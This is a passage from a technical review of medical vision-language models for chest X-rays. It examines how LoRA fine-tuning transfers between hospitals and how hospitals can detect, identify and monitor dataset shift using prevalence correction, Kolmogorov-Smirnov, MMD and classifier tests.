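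Some of the forecasts were too optimistic. XraySigLIP was forecast to need 67 cases of atelectasis, but its AUROC was only 0.81 after training on all the available cases. The forecast for an enlarged heart was 2,365 cases. The patients without a given finding also had no other abnormality in the organ concerned, which makes the task easier than it would be on a ward. XraySigLIP was trained on the same instruction dataset as CheXagent, whose training data include MIMIC-CXR, so its training had probably included many Boston radiographs before the experiment. Nechaev and colleagues measured how many labels a model needs from one hospital to score well on that hospital's patients, and they did not test the models at any other hospital.

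### What low-rank adaptation changes

Training only a final layer limits a model to the image features it already computes. Many groups go further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes the layers inside the network without retraining all of them. Each of those layers multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, *W*. LoRA leaves *W* fixed, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two:

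$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

*A* has *r* rows and *B* has *r* columns. The rank, *r*, is a small number such as 8 or 16, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026), in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*, adapted BioMedCLIP this way with a rank of 8. In each of the 12 blocks of its image encoder, the adapted matrix has 2,304 rows and 768 columns, or about 1.77 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 24,576. The whole add-on, called an adapter, has about 295,000 weights and takes up 1.13 MB. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

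An adapter with 295,000 weights is small for a neural network, but it still has about 100 weights for each of the 2,955 studies that researchers usually take from OpenI for report generation. Far fewer are enough to fit a model to one hospital's disease rates and labeling practices. Suppose 10% of the pretraining images showed pneumonia and 1% of the fine-tuning images do. The odds of pneumonia before seeing the image fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 99, so a model that fits the new data needs 11 times as much evidence from the image to reach the same probability of pneumonia. An adapter can make this adjustment by lowering the pneumonia output by the same amount for every patient, without changing how the model interprets the lungs. At a hospital where 10% of patients have pneumonia, the adapted model would then miss many of them. If the local labels count every "possible pneumonia" as a case, the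 adapter can similarly learn to report pneumonia more readily.

Some fine-tuning recipes make this even easier by training the layer that computes next-word probabilities along with the LoRA adapters. The model can then adapt to how often a hospital uses a word by changing the weights for that word directly. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) uses such a recipe, following MedGemma's official notebook.

There is also direct evidence that most of the adapting can happen in the language part of the model. *Beyond Language Optimization* (2026) trained a report generator based on Qwen3-VL with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good answers. Reinforcement learning made the reports more clinically accurate. But swapping the image encoders of the versions before and after this stage barely changed either one's scores, and keeping the encoder fixed during reinforcement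 learning made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning does not reliably remove old shortcuts either. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines one component of an image network that responds to annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. It responded to them in 123 images before fine-tuning, and in 121 of those after researchers had retrained all 12 layers. The overall rate rose from 61.5% to 62.5%, too small a change to show that fine-tuning strengthens the response, which the paper suggests it may do. Still, a hospital cannot assume that training on its own radiographs has removed a shortcut, particularly if its annotations follow a consistent pattern.

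### ChexReason: 3,000 examples from Boston

ChexReason is the closest thing to a test of fine-tuning a current VLM on an OpenI-sized dataset. In *Benchmark Success, Clinical Failure*, Berger, Bergau and colleagues (2025) made it from MedGemma 4B by applying rank-16 LoRA to the language part and keeping the image encoder fixed. They trained it only on images from MIMIC-CXR and tested it on images from Stanford's CheXpert and from the NIH, so both tests were external.

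The supervised stage used 2,000 radiographs, each with a written line of reasoning and a list of findings. To get the reasoning, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5, a Google model, the correct labels and asked it to write as if it had worked them out itself. Radiologists in Bonn reviewed 100 examples and helped improve the instructions. The reinforcement stage used another 1,000 radiographs and worked as follows:

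1. The model writes four answers for the same radiograph.
2. A program scores each answer by dividing the number of findings it shares with the correct list by the number that appear in either list. If the patient has edema and an effusion, the answer "edema" scores 1/2, and "edema, effusion, pneumonia" scores 2/3.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less so.
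4. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its supervised version.

The table shows the macro-F1. The middle column averages the published scores for the nine labels that the NIH test also used.

| | Stanford, 14 labels | Stanford, 9 shared labels | NIH, same 9 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B before fine-tuning | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After the supervised stage | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
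| After the reinforcement stage | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

The supervised stage cut the Stanford score by 22% and raised the NIH score by 23%. The reinforcement stage then raised the Stanford score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. After both stages, the model was slightly worse than the original MedGemma at Stanford and no better at the NIH.

Berger and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in labelling. Boston and Stanford use the same 14 labels and the same conventions for applying them, while the NIH labels come from a different system. A reward based on Boston labels would therefore teach the model conventions that help at Stanford but not at the NIH.

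The scores for individual findings only partly support this. At Stanford, about two thirds of the reinforcement stage's gain came from "lung opacity", a broad label that the NIH test did not include. Its score rose from 0.161 to 0.743, while the gain on the nine labels that both tests include was only 0.010. The supervised stage's gain at the NIH also came mostly from one finding, pneumothorax (air around the lung), where the score rose from zero for the original MedGemma to 0.416. The average for the other eight findings rose from 0.273 to 0.284 after the supervised stage, then fell to 0.234 after the reinforcement stage.

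The tests used 518 Stanford images and 488 NIH images, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Suppose 24 of the 488 NIH patients had a pneumothorax and the model reported one in 24 patients. Ten correct calls would give an F1 of 0.42 and eight would give 0.33, so two patients would account for most of the fall to the reinforcement version's 0.317. If every finding were about this rare, the standard error of the nine-finding average would be roughly 0.03. The NIH average rose and then fell by 0.056, about twice that standard error. This is suggestive but weak evidence that reinforcement learning generally harms transfer.

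Fine-tuning brought no clear improvement even at the training hospital. On 500 other Boston images, MedGemma had a macro-F1 of 0.270 before fine-tuning, using the best of nine prompts. It had 0.253 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.258 after reinforcement learning. The first figure is slightly inflated because the prompt was chosen on the same images. MedGemma had also already trained on Boston data, so 3,000 more examples may have added little. The choice of starting model made a larger difference. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL, a general model of similar size, scored 0.062 at the NIH, a quarter of MedGemma's score there.

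Berger and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning itself made ChexReason transfer poorly, partly because Nvidia's NV-Reason-CXR-3B, which trained in a similar way on about 50 times as much data, scored 0.755 at Stanford and 0.297 at the NIH. But two other papers report larger gains from reinforcement learning on outside data than on familiar data. In *Astra* (2026), a report generator for chest CT, it improved the score for extracted findings by 11% on the training collection and by an average of 32% on six outside ones. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes a program that extracts findings from report text, without images. Reinforcement learning changed its main score by at most 0.3 points on familiar reports and raised it by 1.5 to 2.9 points on NIH reports, though the interval for the largest model just included zero. Astra's results also depended strongly on the choice of reward, so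 the labels behind ChexReason's reward are a more likely cause than the training method.

### Base models and their medical versions

MedGemma and LLaVA-Med are general models adapted on much more medical data than OpenI contains, so comparing them with their general versions shows what a large adaptation achieves. *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?* (McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues, 2026) compared MedGemma with Gemma and LLaVA-Med with LLaVA on four yes-or-no tasks: detecting tumors in brain scans, pneumonia in chest X-rays, skin cancer, and breast cancer in tissue samples. Each task had 50 positive and 50 negative images, and the researchers asked about each image using six wordings and two answer formats.

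On brain tumors, the easiest task, medical training raised average F1 from 70% (Gemma) to 83% (MedGemma) but lowered it from 66% (LLaVA) to 25% (LLaVA-Med). On breast tissue, MedGemma scored 38%, below Gemma.

On chest X-rays, MedGemma did gain from its medical training. When asked for one-word answers, it classified 56 to 76 of the 100 images correctly, depending on the wording. Gemma classified 15 to 56 correctly, partly because it declined to answer up to 84 times. LLaVA-Med got exactly 50 right under all six wordings, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer. But MedGemma's accuracy rose from 56% to 75% just from listing "no pneumonia" before "pneumonia" among the answers. The task was also easy, since every negative patient came from CheXpert's "no finding" group.

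All the chest images came from one hospital, so these results do not measure how well the models work at other hospitals. They do show that a medical model does not always outperform the general model it was built from, and that a hospital may get very different results from the same model if it changes the wording of the prompt.

### Corrupted images

Another claim for small-sample adaptation concerns image quality. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) used LoRA to adapt BioMedCLIP's image encoder with 10% of the training images from collections covering five kinds of medical image. They tested the adapted model, RobustMedCLIP, on clean images and on copies digitally blurred, brightened, pixelated or filled with noise.

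On chest X-rays sorted into normal, bacterial pneumonia and viral pneumonia, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 60.9% on clean images and from 38.0% to 50.8% on corrupted ones. With only normal and pneumonia as choices, it rose from 52.6% to 87.0% on clean images and from 41.2% to 68.0% on corrupted ones. The gains are large partly because the starting accuracy was low. In the three-way task, 234 of the 624 test images are normal, so a model that labels every image normal scores 37.5%.

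The adapted model also failed under some corruptions. In the two-way task, its accuracy was 40.8% under one kind of noise and 37.8% under another, almost the same as before adaptation. On one of the two sets of eye photographs, adaptation lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 12.8% even on clean images.

Both chest datasets are versions of the Guangzhou children's collection, with 5,856 images each, so the adapted model was trained and tested on patients from one hospital. Artificial blur can imitate part of a change of scanner, but it does not change the patients, the disease prevalence or the labelling. Imam and colleagues suggest that variety in the training data matters more than volume. They compare their five kinds of image to a handful of diverse institutions, but they did not test that comparison with actual institutions.

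It is also unclear whether LoRA makes models more or less sensitive to poor images than full fine-tuning, which retrains every weight. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), models adapted with LoRA degraded nearly twice as much as fully fine-tuned ones. In *MoPET* (2026), LoRA was the most robust of five methods. The amount of data may matter. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) cites an experiment on skin images in which LoRA outperformed full fine-tuning only when about 80% or less of the training data was available.

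### More hospitals in the training data

Pretraining on many datasets helps a lot compared with no pretraining, but adding more variety helps much less. *OpenMedQ* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and Gevaert, 2026) started from the BioMedCLIP image encoder and trained it further on 14 pooled public datasets, including OpenI, with about 3.35 million training samples in total. After fine-tuning on eight other medical classification datasets, the new encoder had an average macro-F1 of 0.757, against 0.745 for BioMedCLIP and 0.616 for a network trained from scratch. Because the fine-tuning on each dataset came before the testing, these scores measure how well an encoder adapts, not how well it works at a new hospital without adaptation.

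Self-supervised pretraining needs no labels, so hospitals can contribute radiographs that nobody has annotated. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* pretrained an encoder on NIH and Stanford images, then trained a final layer on only 240 NIH pneumonia cases. On the RSNA set, whose images also come from the NIH, the model reached an AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.674 for an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs. But a simple classifier given the embeddings could still tell NIH images from Stanford images 98.9% of the time, so a model trained on them could still use the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found in pooled data.

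Self-supervised encoders have transferred well when trained with more labels. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) reports tests of classifiers that started from DINOv3, a self-supervised encoder, and other pretrained encoders, and were trained on 153,255 Boston images. Their AUROC gaps on Stanford images were 2.3 to 2.7 points. But a group fine-tuning on OpenI has only about one-fiftieth as many images.

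Hospitals that cannot share images can use federated training. Each hospital trains on its own patients and sends only its updated weights to a central server, which averages them and returns the result for another round. LoRA suits this well because its adapters are small. It stores each weight change as a product *BA* of two matrices, and averaging the *B*s and the *A*s separately can erase what was learned. If training gives one hospital *B* = 1 and *A* = 1 and another *B* = −1 and *A* = −1, both have made the same change, since *BA* = 1 in each case, but the separate averages are both zero. The server has to average the products instead.

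Poudel and colleagues did this with four collections. They also trained an adapter at each hospital alone and tested it at the other three, which gives the clearest picture available of what local fine-tuning does elsewhere. The scores are average AUROCs over five findings:

| Adapter trained on | Training images | NIH | Stanford | Vietnam | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 0 | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
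| NIH | 77,872 | 0.771 | 0.694 | 0.794 | 0.845 |
| Stanford | 153,182 | 0.642 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.580 |
| Vietnam | 12,000 | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.831 | 0.841 |
| Spain | 65,173 | 0.722 | 0.673 | 0.812 | 0.887 |
| All four, federated | | 0.771 | 0.732 | 0.847 | 0.859 |
| All four, pooled | | 0.790 | 0.685 | 0.885 | 0.888 |

In 12 tests of an adapter at a hospital other than the one it was trained on, the adapted model beat the unadapted one 7 times and scored below it 5 times. The NIH and Spanish adapters helped everywhere. The Vietnamese adapter, trained on the smallest dataset, raised the score at home by 0.154 and in Spain by 0.097, but lowered it at the NIH and slightly at Stanford. The Stanford adapter had the most training images but made the model worse everywhere, including at Stanford. Poudel and colleagues suspect the labels are the cause, because they had counted every uncertain Stanford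 label as positive. If so, that decision also lowered the scores on the other three datasets.

The federated adapter averaged 0.802, against 0.776 for the best single-hospital adapter and 0.812 for the model trained on pooled images. It did better than the NIH adapter on all three non-NIH collections. But all four test collections had also supplied training images, so the federated and pooled scores are internal. Each configuration was also run only once, so the small differences are unreliable. Conventional classifiers provide better evidence on unfamiliar hospitals. *Federated Continual Learning for Privacy-Preserving Hospital Imaging Classification* (2026) summarises a study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who used more than 610,000 radiographs from five datasets and found that federated training improved performance on outside data compared with training at one site.

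### Fine-tuning at the hospital that will use the model

If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own patients and uses it only there, it doesn't matter to that hospital whether the model gets worse elsewhere. The evidence for this use is mostly encouraging. Chamveha and colleagues report that local adaptation closed much of the gap for Thai patients in their earlier work. In *nnFoundation* (2026), partner institutions fine-tuned pretrained models for three-dimensional scans on their own data, without sharing it with the developers. Across sites, the pretrained models performed better than models trained from scratch, with the largest gains where data were scarce.

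When a group fine-tunes a model on OpenI and passes it on to other hospitals, only Indiana gets the benefit of local adaptation. The usual experiments would not reveal a loss elsewhere. *PriorRG* (2025), for example, tested a Boston-trained report generator on OpenI's test split before and after fine-tuning it on OpenI's training split. Comparing the two results shows how much fine-tuning helps in Indiana. To find out whether it makes the model worse in Boston, the researchers would need to retest the model on Boston patients after fine-tuning.

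Researchers who have tested fine-tuned models on other data have found losses, though the clearest example comes from brain scans. In *ASCHOPLEX encounters Dafne* (2025), a program that outlines a structure in the brain adapted well to each new dataset, but the adapted versions did worse on the original data and on data that none of them had seen. Fine-tuning on all four new datasets together produced a more general model, but it was less accurate on each dataset than a model tuned for that dataset alone. Adding the datasets one at a time and combining the updates largely avoided the loss on the original data.

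Another way to avoid forgetting is to train a separate adapter for each hospital. *CARL-CXR* (2026) describes a classifier with a fixed image encoder, one small adapter for Boston, another for Stanford, and a selector that chooses between them for each radiograph. The adapters and selector add 2.3 MB, or 0.08% of the encoder's size. Training the Stanford adapter doesn't change the Boston one, so the classifier kept most of its Boston performance. A third hospital has no adapter, so the selector can only choose the Boston or Stanford adapter for its radiographs.

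## How can a hospital detect and identify a shift before it has labels?

A hospital that installs a model trained elsewhere soon has thousands of new radiographs, but reference labels come more slowly because a person has to read each image or check each report. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) suggests running a new model at first with its output hidden from clinicians. The hospital then has unlabelled images and the model's answers to them, which is enough for several statistical tests for shift.

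### The kinds of shift

Write *X* for an image and *Y* for its label. The distribution of the two together can be split in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)$$

*P*(*Y*) is the prevalence, and *P*(*X*) is the mix of images the hospital takes. The other two terms describe what images look like for patients with and without the finding, $P(X\mid Y)$, and how likely an image is to carry the label, $P(Y\mid X)$. The main kinds of shift differ in which term changes:

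| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X\mid Y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter |
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y\mid X)$ | A new scanner (acquisition shift) or older patients |
| Changed labelling practice | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | "Possible pneumonia" starts to count as pneumonia |
| Mixed shift | Several terms | | A move from an outpatient clinic to an intensive care unit |

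Under prevalence shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ has to change. A hazy patch on a radiograph is stronger evidence of pneumonia during an epidemic than in a quiet month, although pneumonia looks the same in both. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) mistakenly define prevalence shift with $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed. The error doesn't affect their method, because they correctly assume that $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed when they estimate prevalence.

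Treating a new scanner as a covariate shift is a simplification, because the relationship between image and label can change too. For example, the new scanner may give healthy lungs a haze that indicated pneumonia on the old one. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) avoids this problem by including the patient's true anatomy as an unobserved variable. A different patient mix changes the anatomy, while a different scanner changes how the same anatomy appears in the image. The paper also describes manifestation shift, in which the disease itself shows up differently in the body, as it might where patients reach the hospital at a later stage.

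Castro and colleagues also ask whether the image causes the label or the disease causes the image. To tell which, they imagine editing the image before anyone labels it, which could change a radiologist's reading but not a laboratory result. Prevalence shift makes most sense for labels like the laboratory result, while changed labelling practice makes most sense for labels based on the image. Labels extracted from radiology reports, like OpenI's, fall in between, because the radiologist may have seen the patient's blood tests as well as the image.

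Finlayson and colleagues group the causes of shifts into changes in technology, in patients and setting, and in behaviour. In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert made by Epic Systems because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and the alert kept giving false alarms. Fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis as it had before. Less obvious causes of shifts include a software update that redefines a variable and a change in what insurers pay for.

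### When only prevalence changes

Zech and colleagues found pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.0% of OpenI's. Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% at both places, as it would if prevalence were the only difference. Out of 1,000 patients at each:

| | Mount Sinai | OpenI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 342 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 274 | 8 |
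| Patients without pneumonia | 658 | 990 |
| Of these, flagged | 66 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 81% | 7.5% |
| Pneumonia among patients not flagged | 10% | 0.2% |

The model performs equally well on images from both places, but in Indiana more than nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The patients it clears there would be much safer to leave for later.

If the model gives calibrated probabilities, the hospital can correct them for the new prevalence. The evidence in the image counts for as much as before, and only the odds of pneumonia before seeing the image change, so a score *p* becomes *p*′, where π is the old prevalence and π′ the new one:

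$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Correcting for a drop in pneumonia prevalence from 34.2% to 1.0% divides each patient's odds of pneumonia by about 51. A score of 0.50 becomes about 0.02, and a score of 0.90 becomes about 0.15. Only patients who originally scored above about 0.98 are still more likely than not to have pneumonia. The correction keeps patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

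The real move from New York to Indiana also changed the machines and the definition of a pneumonia case, and the correction would not fix either difference.

### Estimating prevalence from the model's answers

The correction requires the new prevalence, which a hospital without labels doesn't know. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) estimates it from the model's predictions. In the paper's example, a pneumonia model trained when 0.1% of patients had the disease flags 5% of patients in January. The true rate is probably higher, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to classify unclear cases as healthy.

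For a yes-or-no finding, their method comes down to a short formula. The share of patients the model flags, *r*, consists of true alarms and false ones, so

$$\pi'=\frac{r-(1-\text{specificity})}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

In the example above, the model flags 107 of every 1,000 patients in Indiana. The formula gives (0.107 − 0.10)/0.70, or 1%, which is correct.

The estimate is unreliable when a finding is rare. With 500 images, chance variation in *r* alone gives the estimate a standard error of 2 percentage points, so the hospital could not tell 1% from 4%. A small change in the images can cause a similarly large error. If a new scanner lowered the specificity from 90% to 88%, the model would flag 12.7% of patients and the formula would give 3.8%, almost four times the true 1%.

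The method also fails for a model whose answers don't depend on the image, such as LLaVA-Med. Such a model's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the formula divides by zero.

### Three tests for a difference

To find out whether its data differ from the data the model was validated on, a hospital needs a reference set of images from the original hospital that the model did not train on. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of testing whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, using small photographs and handwritten digits.

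The simplest test compares the model's outputs:

1. Run the model on the reference set and on the new images, and keep the scores.
2. For every possible score, work out the share of images in each set that score at or below it.
3. Find the largest gap between the two shares. This is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic.
4. Report a shift if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the model scores several findings, divide the 5% by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction), because more tests give more chances of a false alarm.

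With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, a single test detects a shift only if the gap is at least about 0.068. If only prevalence has changed, the largest gap equals the change in prevalence multiplied by the highest value of sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 at any threshold. If that value is 0.70, as in the example, a fall in prevalence from 34.2% to 1.0% produces a gap of 0.23, which the test would easily detect. A rise from 1% to 4% produces a gap of only 0.02, and the hospital would need more than 4,000 new images to distinguish that from chance, even with an unlimited reference set. Most findings in OpenI have a prevalence of a few percent or less, so their prevalence could double or triple at a new hospital without this test detecting it.

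Another test compares the images themselves. An image encoder turns each radiograph into a list of numbers *z*, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two sets of lists are:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\kappa(z_i,z'_j)$$

Here *z* are the *m* reference images and *z*′ the *n* new ones. The function κ measures the similarity of two images and is close to 1 when their features are nearly the same and close to 0 when they are very different. The formula adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If images are 0.60 similar on average within the reference set, 0.62 within the new set and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.12. To test whether this could be due to chance, a program pools all the images, splits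 them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the result, many times. The shift is significant if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value at least as large.

The remaining approach is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart, using half of each set for training and the other half for testing. If the sets come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. With 200 test images, 100 from each set, 115 correct answers would be enough to reject chance at the usual significance level. This test will nearly always detect a shift between two hospitals, because networks can identify a radiograph's hospital almost perfectly, as Zech and colleagues found. It is more useful for monitoring one hospital over time.

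### Which test finds which shift

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tried all three approaches on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. They simulated shifts by drawing the new images only from certain groups, such as patients with other eye diseases. Training a classifier worked best. With 500 training images, it always detected a shift to lower-quality photographs or to patients with other eye diseases. The test on the model's outputs did equally well at detecting the shift to other eye diseases, which affect what the model predicts.

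Only the classifier detected a shift to all-female patients, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. That shift would have been harmless, because the monitored model had a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 98% for both women and men. Its sensitivity did vary between ethnic groups, from 50% to 79%. The shift to patients with other eye diseases raised the model's sensitivity from 58% to 82% but lowered its overall accuracy from 94% to 90%.

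Roschewitz and colleagues tested output and feature comparisons on four datasets, each with its own prediction task. They made prevalence shifts in all four by resampling, and added other shifts where the data allowed:

| Dataset | Task | Reference set | New sample | Other shifts simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA Pneumonia (chest X-rays) | Pneumonia | 2,000 images | 100 to 1,000 images | Share of women |
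| PadChest (chest X-rays) | Pneumonia | 2,000 images | 100 to 1,000 images | Share of women, two scanners |
| EMBED (US mammograms) | Breast density, four classes | 1,000 exams | 50 to 250 exams | Six scanners |
| RETINA (retinal photographs from India, France and the US) | Diabetic eye disease | 1,000 images | 100 to 1,000 images | Mix of the three sources |

The researchers repeated every comparison 200 times with fresh samples. They ran each image through a ResNet-50 encoder and reduced the output to 32 numbers before calculating the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

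Output tests were clearly better at detecting prevalence shifts. Feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts on average, even with 1,000 new images. Feature tests were better at detecting covariate shifts. With 250 mammography exams, they detected at least 80% of scanner shifts with every encoder except one with random weights, while the output test detected 25%. On chest X-rays, the output test detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, which is about its false-alarm rate.

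The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle shifts. Encoders trained without labels detected 85% of the changes in the share of women when given 250 images, and all of them when given 1,000. The pneumonia model's own encoder did worse, as did one trained on labelled photographs. Neither detected a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25% in the RSNA data, even with large samples. Training an encoder to recognise pneumonia does little to preserve information about anything else. An encoder trained without labels on everyday photographs did about as well as one trained on medical images, so a hospital can download one instead of training its own.

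Koch and colleagues had found MMD the weakest of their three methods. The findings probably differ because Koch and colleagues trained a small network for each comparison, while Roschewitz and colleagues used large pretrained encoders.

### Identifying the shift

A hospital needs to know which kind of shift has occurred because the remedies differ. The odds correction works for a change in prevalence but can make the model's scores less accurate after a change of scanner. Suppose a new scanner makes every radiograph look slightly more like pneumonia. The model flags more patients, and the prevalence formula counts the extra patients as real cases. The correction then raises every score, even though the scores were already too high.

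Roschewitz and colleagues therefore combined the two tests into a procedure that names the shift:

1. Run the output test for each class and the feature test once, with a Bonferroni correction across all of them. If nothing is significant, report no shift.
2. Otherwise, estimate the prevalence in the new data from the model's probabilities.
3. Resample the reference set so that its prevalence matches the estimate.
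4. Repeat the feature test against the resampled reference set. If the difference has gone, report a prevalence shift.
5. If the difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Repeat the output test. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report a mixed shift. In all other cases, report a covariate shift alone.

For step 2, they use a published method that finds a weight *w* for each class, the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one. (One line of the preprint defines the ratio the other way up, but the remaining formulas need it this way.) The method looks for the weights that come closest to satisfying

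$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{x}\frac{p(i\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,p(j\mid x)}=P_{\text{ref}}(i)$$

for every class *i*. Here *p*(*i*|*x*) is the model's probability of class *i* for new image *x*, *m* is the number of new images, and the right-hand side is the share of class *i* in the reference set. Dividing by the weighted sum undoes the change in the patient mix, so with the right weights the average probability returns to its old value. This uses the full probabilities, whereas the earlier formula uses only yes-or-no answers, but it still assumes that $P(X\mid Y)$ is fixed.

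The procedure identified most simulated shifts correctly:

| Shift | New images | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 500 | 85% |
| Prevalence | 1,000 | 95% |
| Scanner or image source | 500 (250 exams for mammograms) | 89% |
| Share of women | 500 | Over 90% at all but one level of shift |
| Mixed | 1,000 | 85% |

When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms about 5% of the time, as designed, and slightly more often on the mammograms.

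With 1,000 images from PadChest, the procedure from Roschewitz and colleagues identified 75% of the shifts that combined prevalence with the share of women and 77% of those that combined prevalence with the scanner. On the mammograms, it identified 79% of mixed shifts. These results don't support their conclusion that 500 new images are enough for over 80% accuracy across all shifts and datasets. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere should expect mixed shifts, so the mixed-shift figures are more relevant than the overall claim. The procedure can also misidentify a scanner change that raises the model's scores as a mixed shift, because resampling the reference set can make the outputs match again even when the prevalence hasn't changed.

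The simulations are also easier than a real move between hospitals. Roschewitz and colleagues created each shift by resampling one dataset, or three for the retinal photographs, so they could change only one or two things at a time. They did not simulate a change in labelling. The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, because both are covariate shifts. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded details such as age and sex to separate the two. A hospital comparing its images with OpenI's could do this only in part, because fewer than a third of OpenI's images have the patient's sex recorded.

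OpenI also has too few pneumonia cases for step 3. If a hospital has a pneumonia prevalence of 34%, a reference set of 2,000 images would need 684 pneumonia cases, and OpenI has 39. The hospital could repeat each case about 18 times, but the feature test would then tend to report a difference just because the copies are identical. Or it could shrink the reference set to about 114 images, which is too few to detect a subtle shift.

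### Harmless shifts and hidden harm

A detected shift may have no effect on the model's performance. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, showed this with PathGen-CLIP, a contrastive VLM trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and text. They used it zero-shot to detect tumors in tissue images from five hospitals. The model had not been trained on these images. Three hospitals used the same scanner model and served as the reference, and the other two each used a different one.

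By all four shift measures, both new hospitals were very different from the reference. By Mahalanobis distance, the fourth hospital was about 130 times as far from the reference as samples of the reference data normally are, and the fifth was about 270 times as far. The AUROC fell by about 0.25 at the fourth hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the fifth, which had the larger shift.

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports the same result for models that make predictions from tables, such as bank or hospital records. In four datasets where accuracy fell by less than about 5 percentage points, or not at all, all five standard shift detectors could tell the old data from the new with an AUROC of at least 0.9. Shift tests respond to any change in the data, including changes among patients the model already handles well, but accuracy falls only when more of the patients are ones the model gets wrong.

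A model can also get worse without a test detecting any shift. For example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 17 of every 100 patients at a hospital where 10% have pneumonia. At a new hospital, 20% have pneumonia and the model's specificity is still 90%, but its sensitivity is only 45%. It still flags 17 of every 100 patients, so a test that compares how often it flags patients finds no difference, but it now misses 11 patients in every 100 instead of 2. A test on the image features might detect that the images have changed. But any encoder compresses images, and Rabanser and colleagues point out that a real shift can disappear in the compression, although they consider this unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately.

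Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to use only a few labels to check whether a shift is harmful. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones can rank the new images by how unlike the old ones they look. A radiologist can label the most unusual ones, and the hospital can test the model on them. If the model does badly, the shift is probably harmful. Good results are less reassuring, because the model may make errors on other new images.

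Guan and Zhou propose an indicator that needs no labels. It measures how far the model's probabilities are from 0.5 on average:

$$\text{confidence}=\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-0.5\right|$$

Confidence ranges from 0, when the model is completely uncertain about every image, to 1, when it is completely certain about every image. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the fourth hospital, where the AUROC also fell, and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the fifth, where the AUROC did not fall.

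This is encouraging but amounts to two data points, because the 20 batches they drew from each hospital repeat the same comparison. They also kept tumors at 50% of the images everywhere. If a disease became rarer, a model would have more patients it could confidently clear, and its confidence would rise even if it had started to miss a larger share of the sick. A model can also be confidently wrong, as in the tuberculosis audit by Akhtar and colleagues, where MedSigLIP made many confident mistakes once the comparison patients had other illnesses.

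### Monitoring a vision-language model

*Monitoring* means repeating such tests as new patients arrive. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) distinguishes drift, a change in the whole stream of data, from single outliers. A knee X-ray sent to a chest model is an outlier, and the hospital should discard the model's answer for that image. Drift may be a reason to retrain the model or stop using it.

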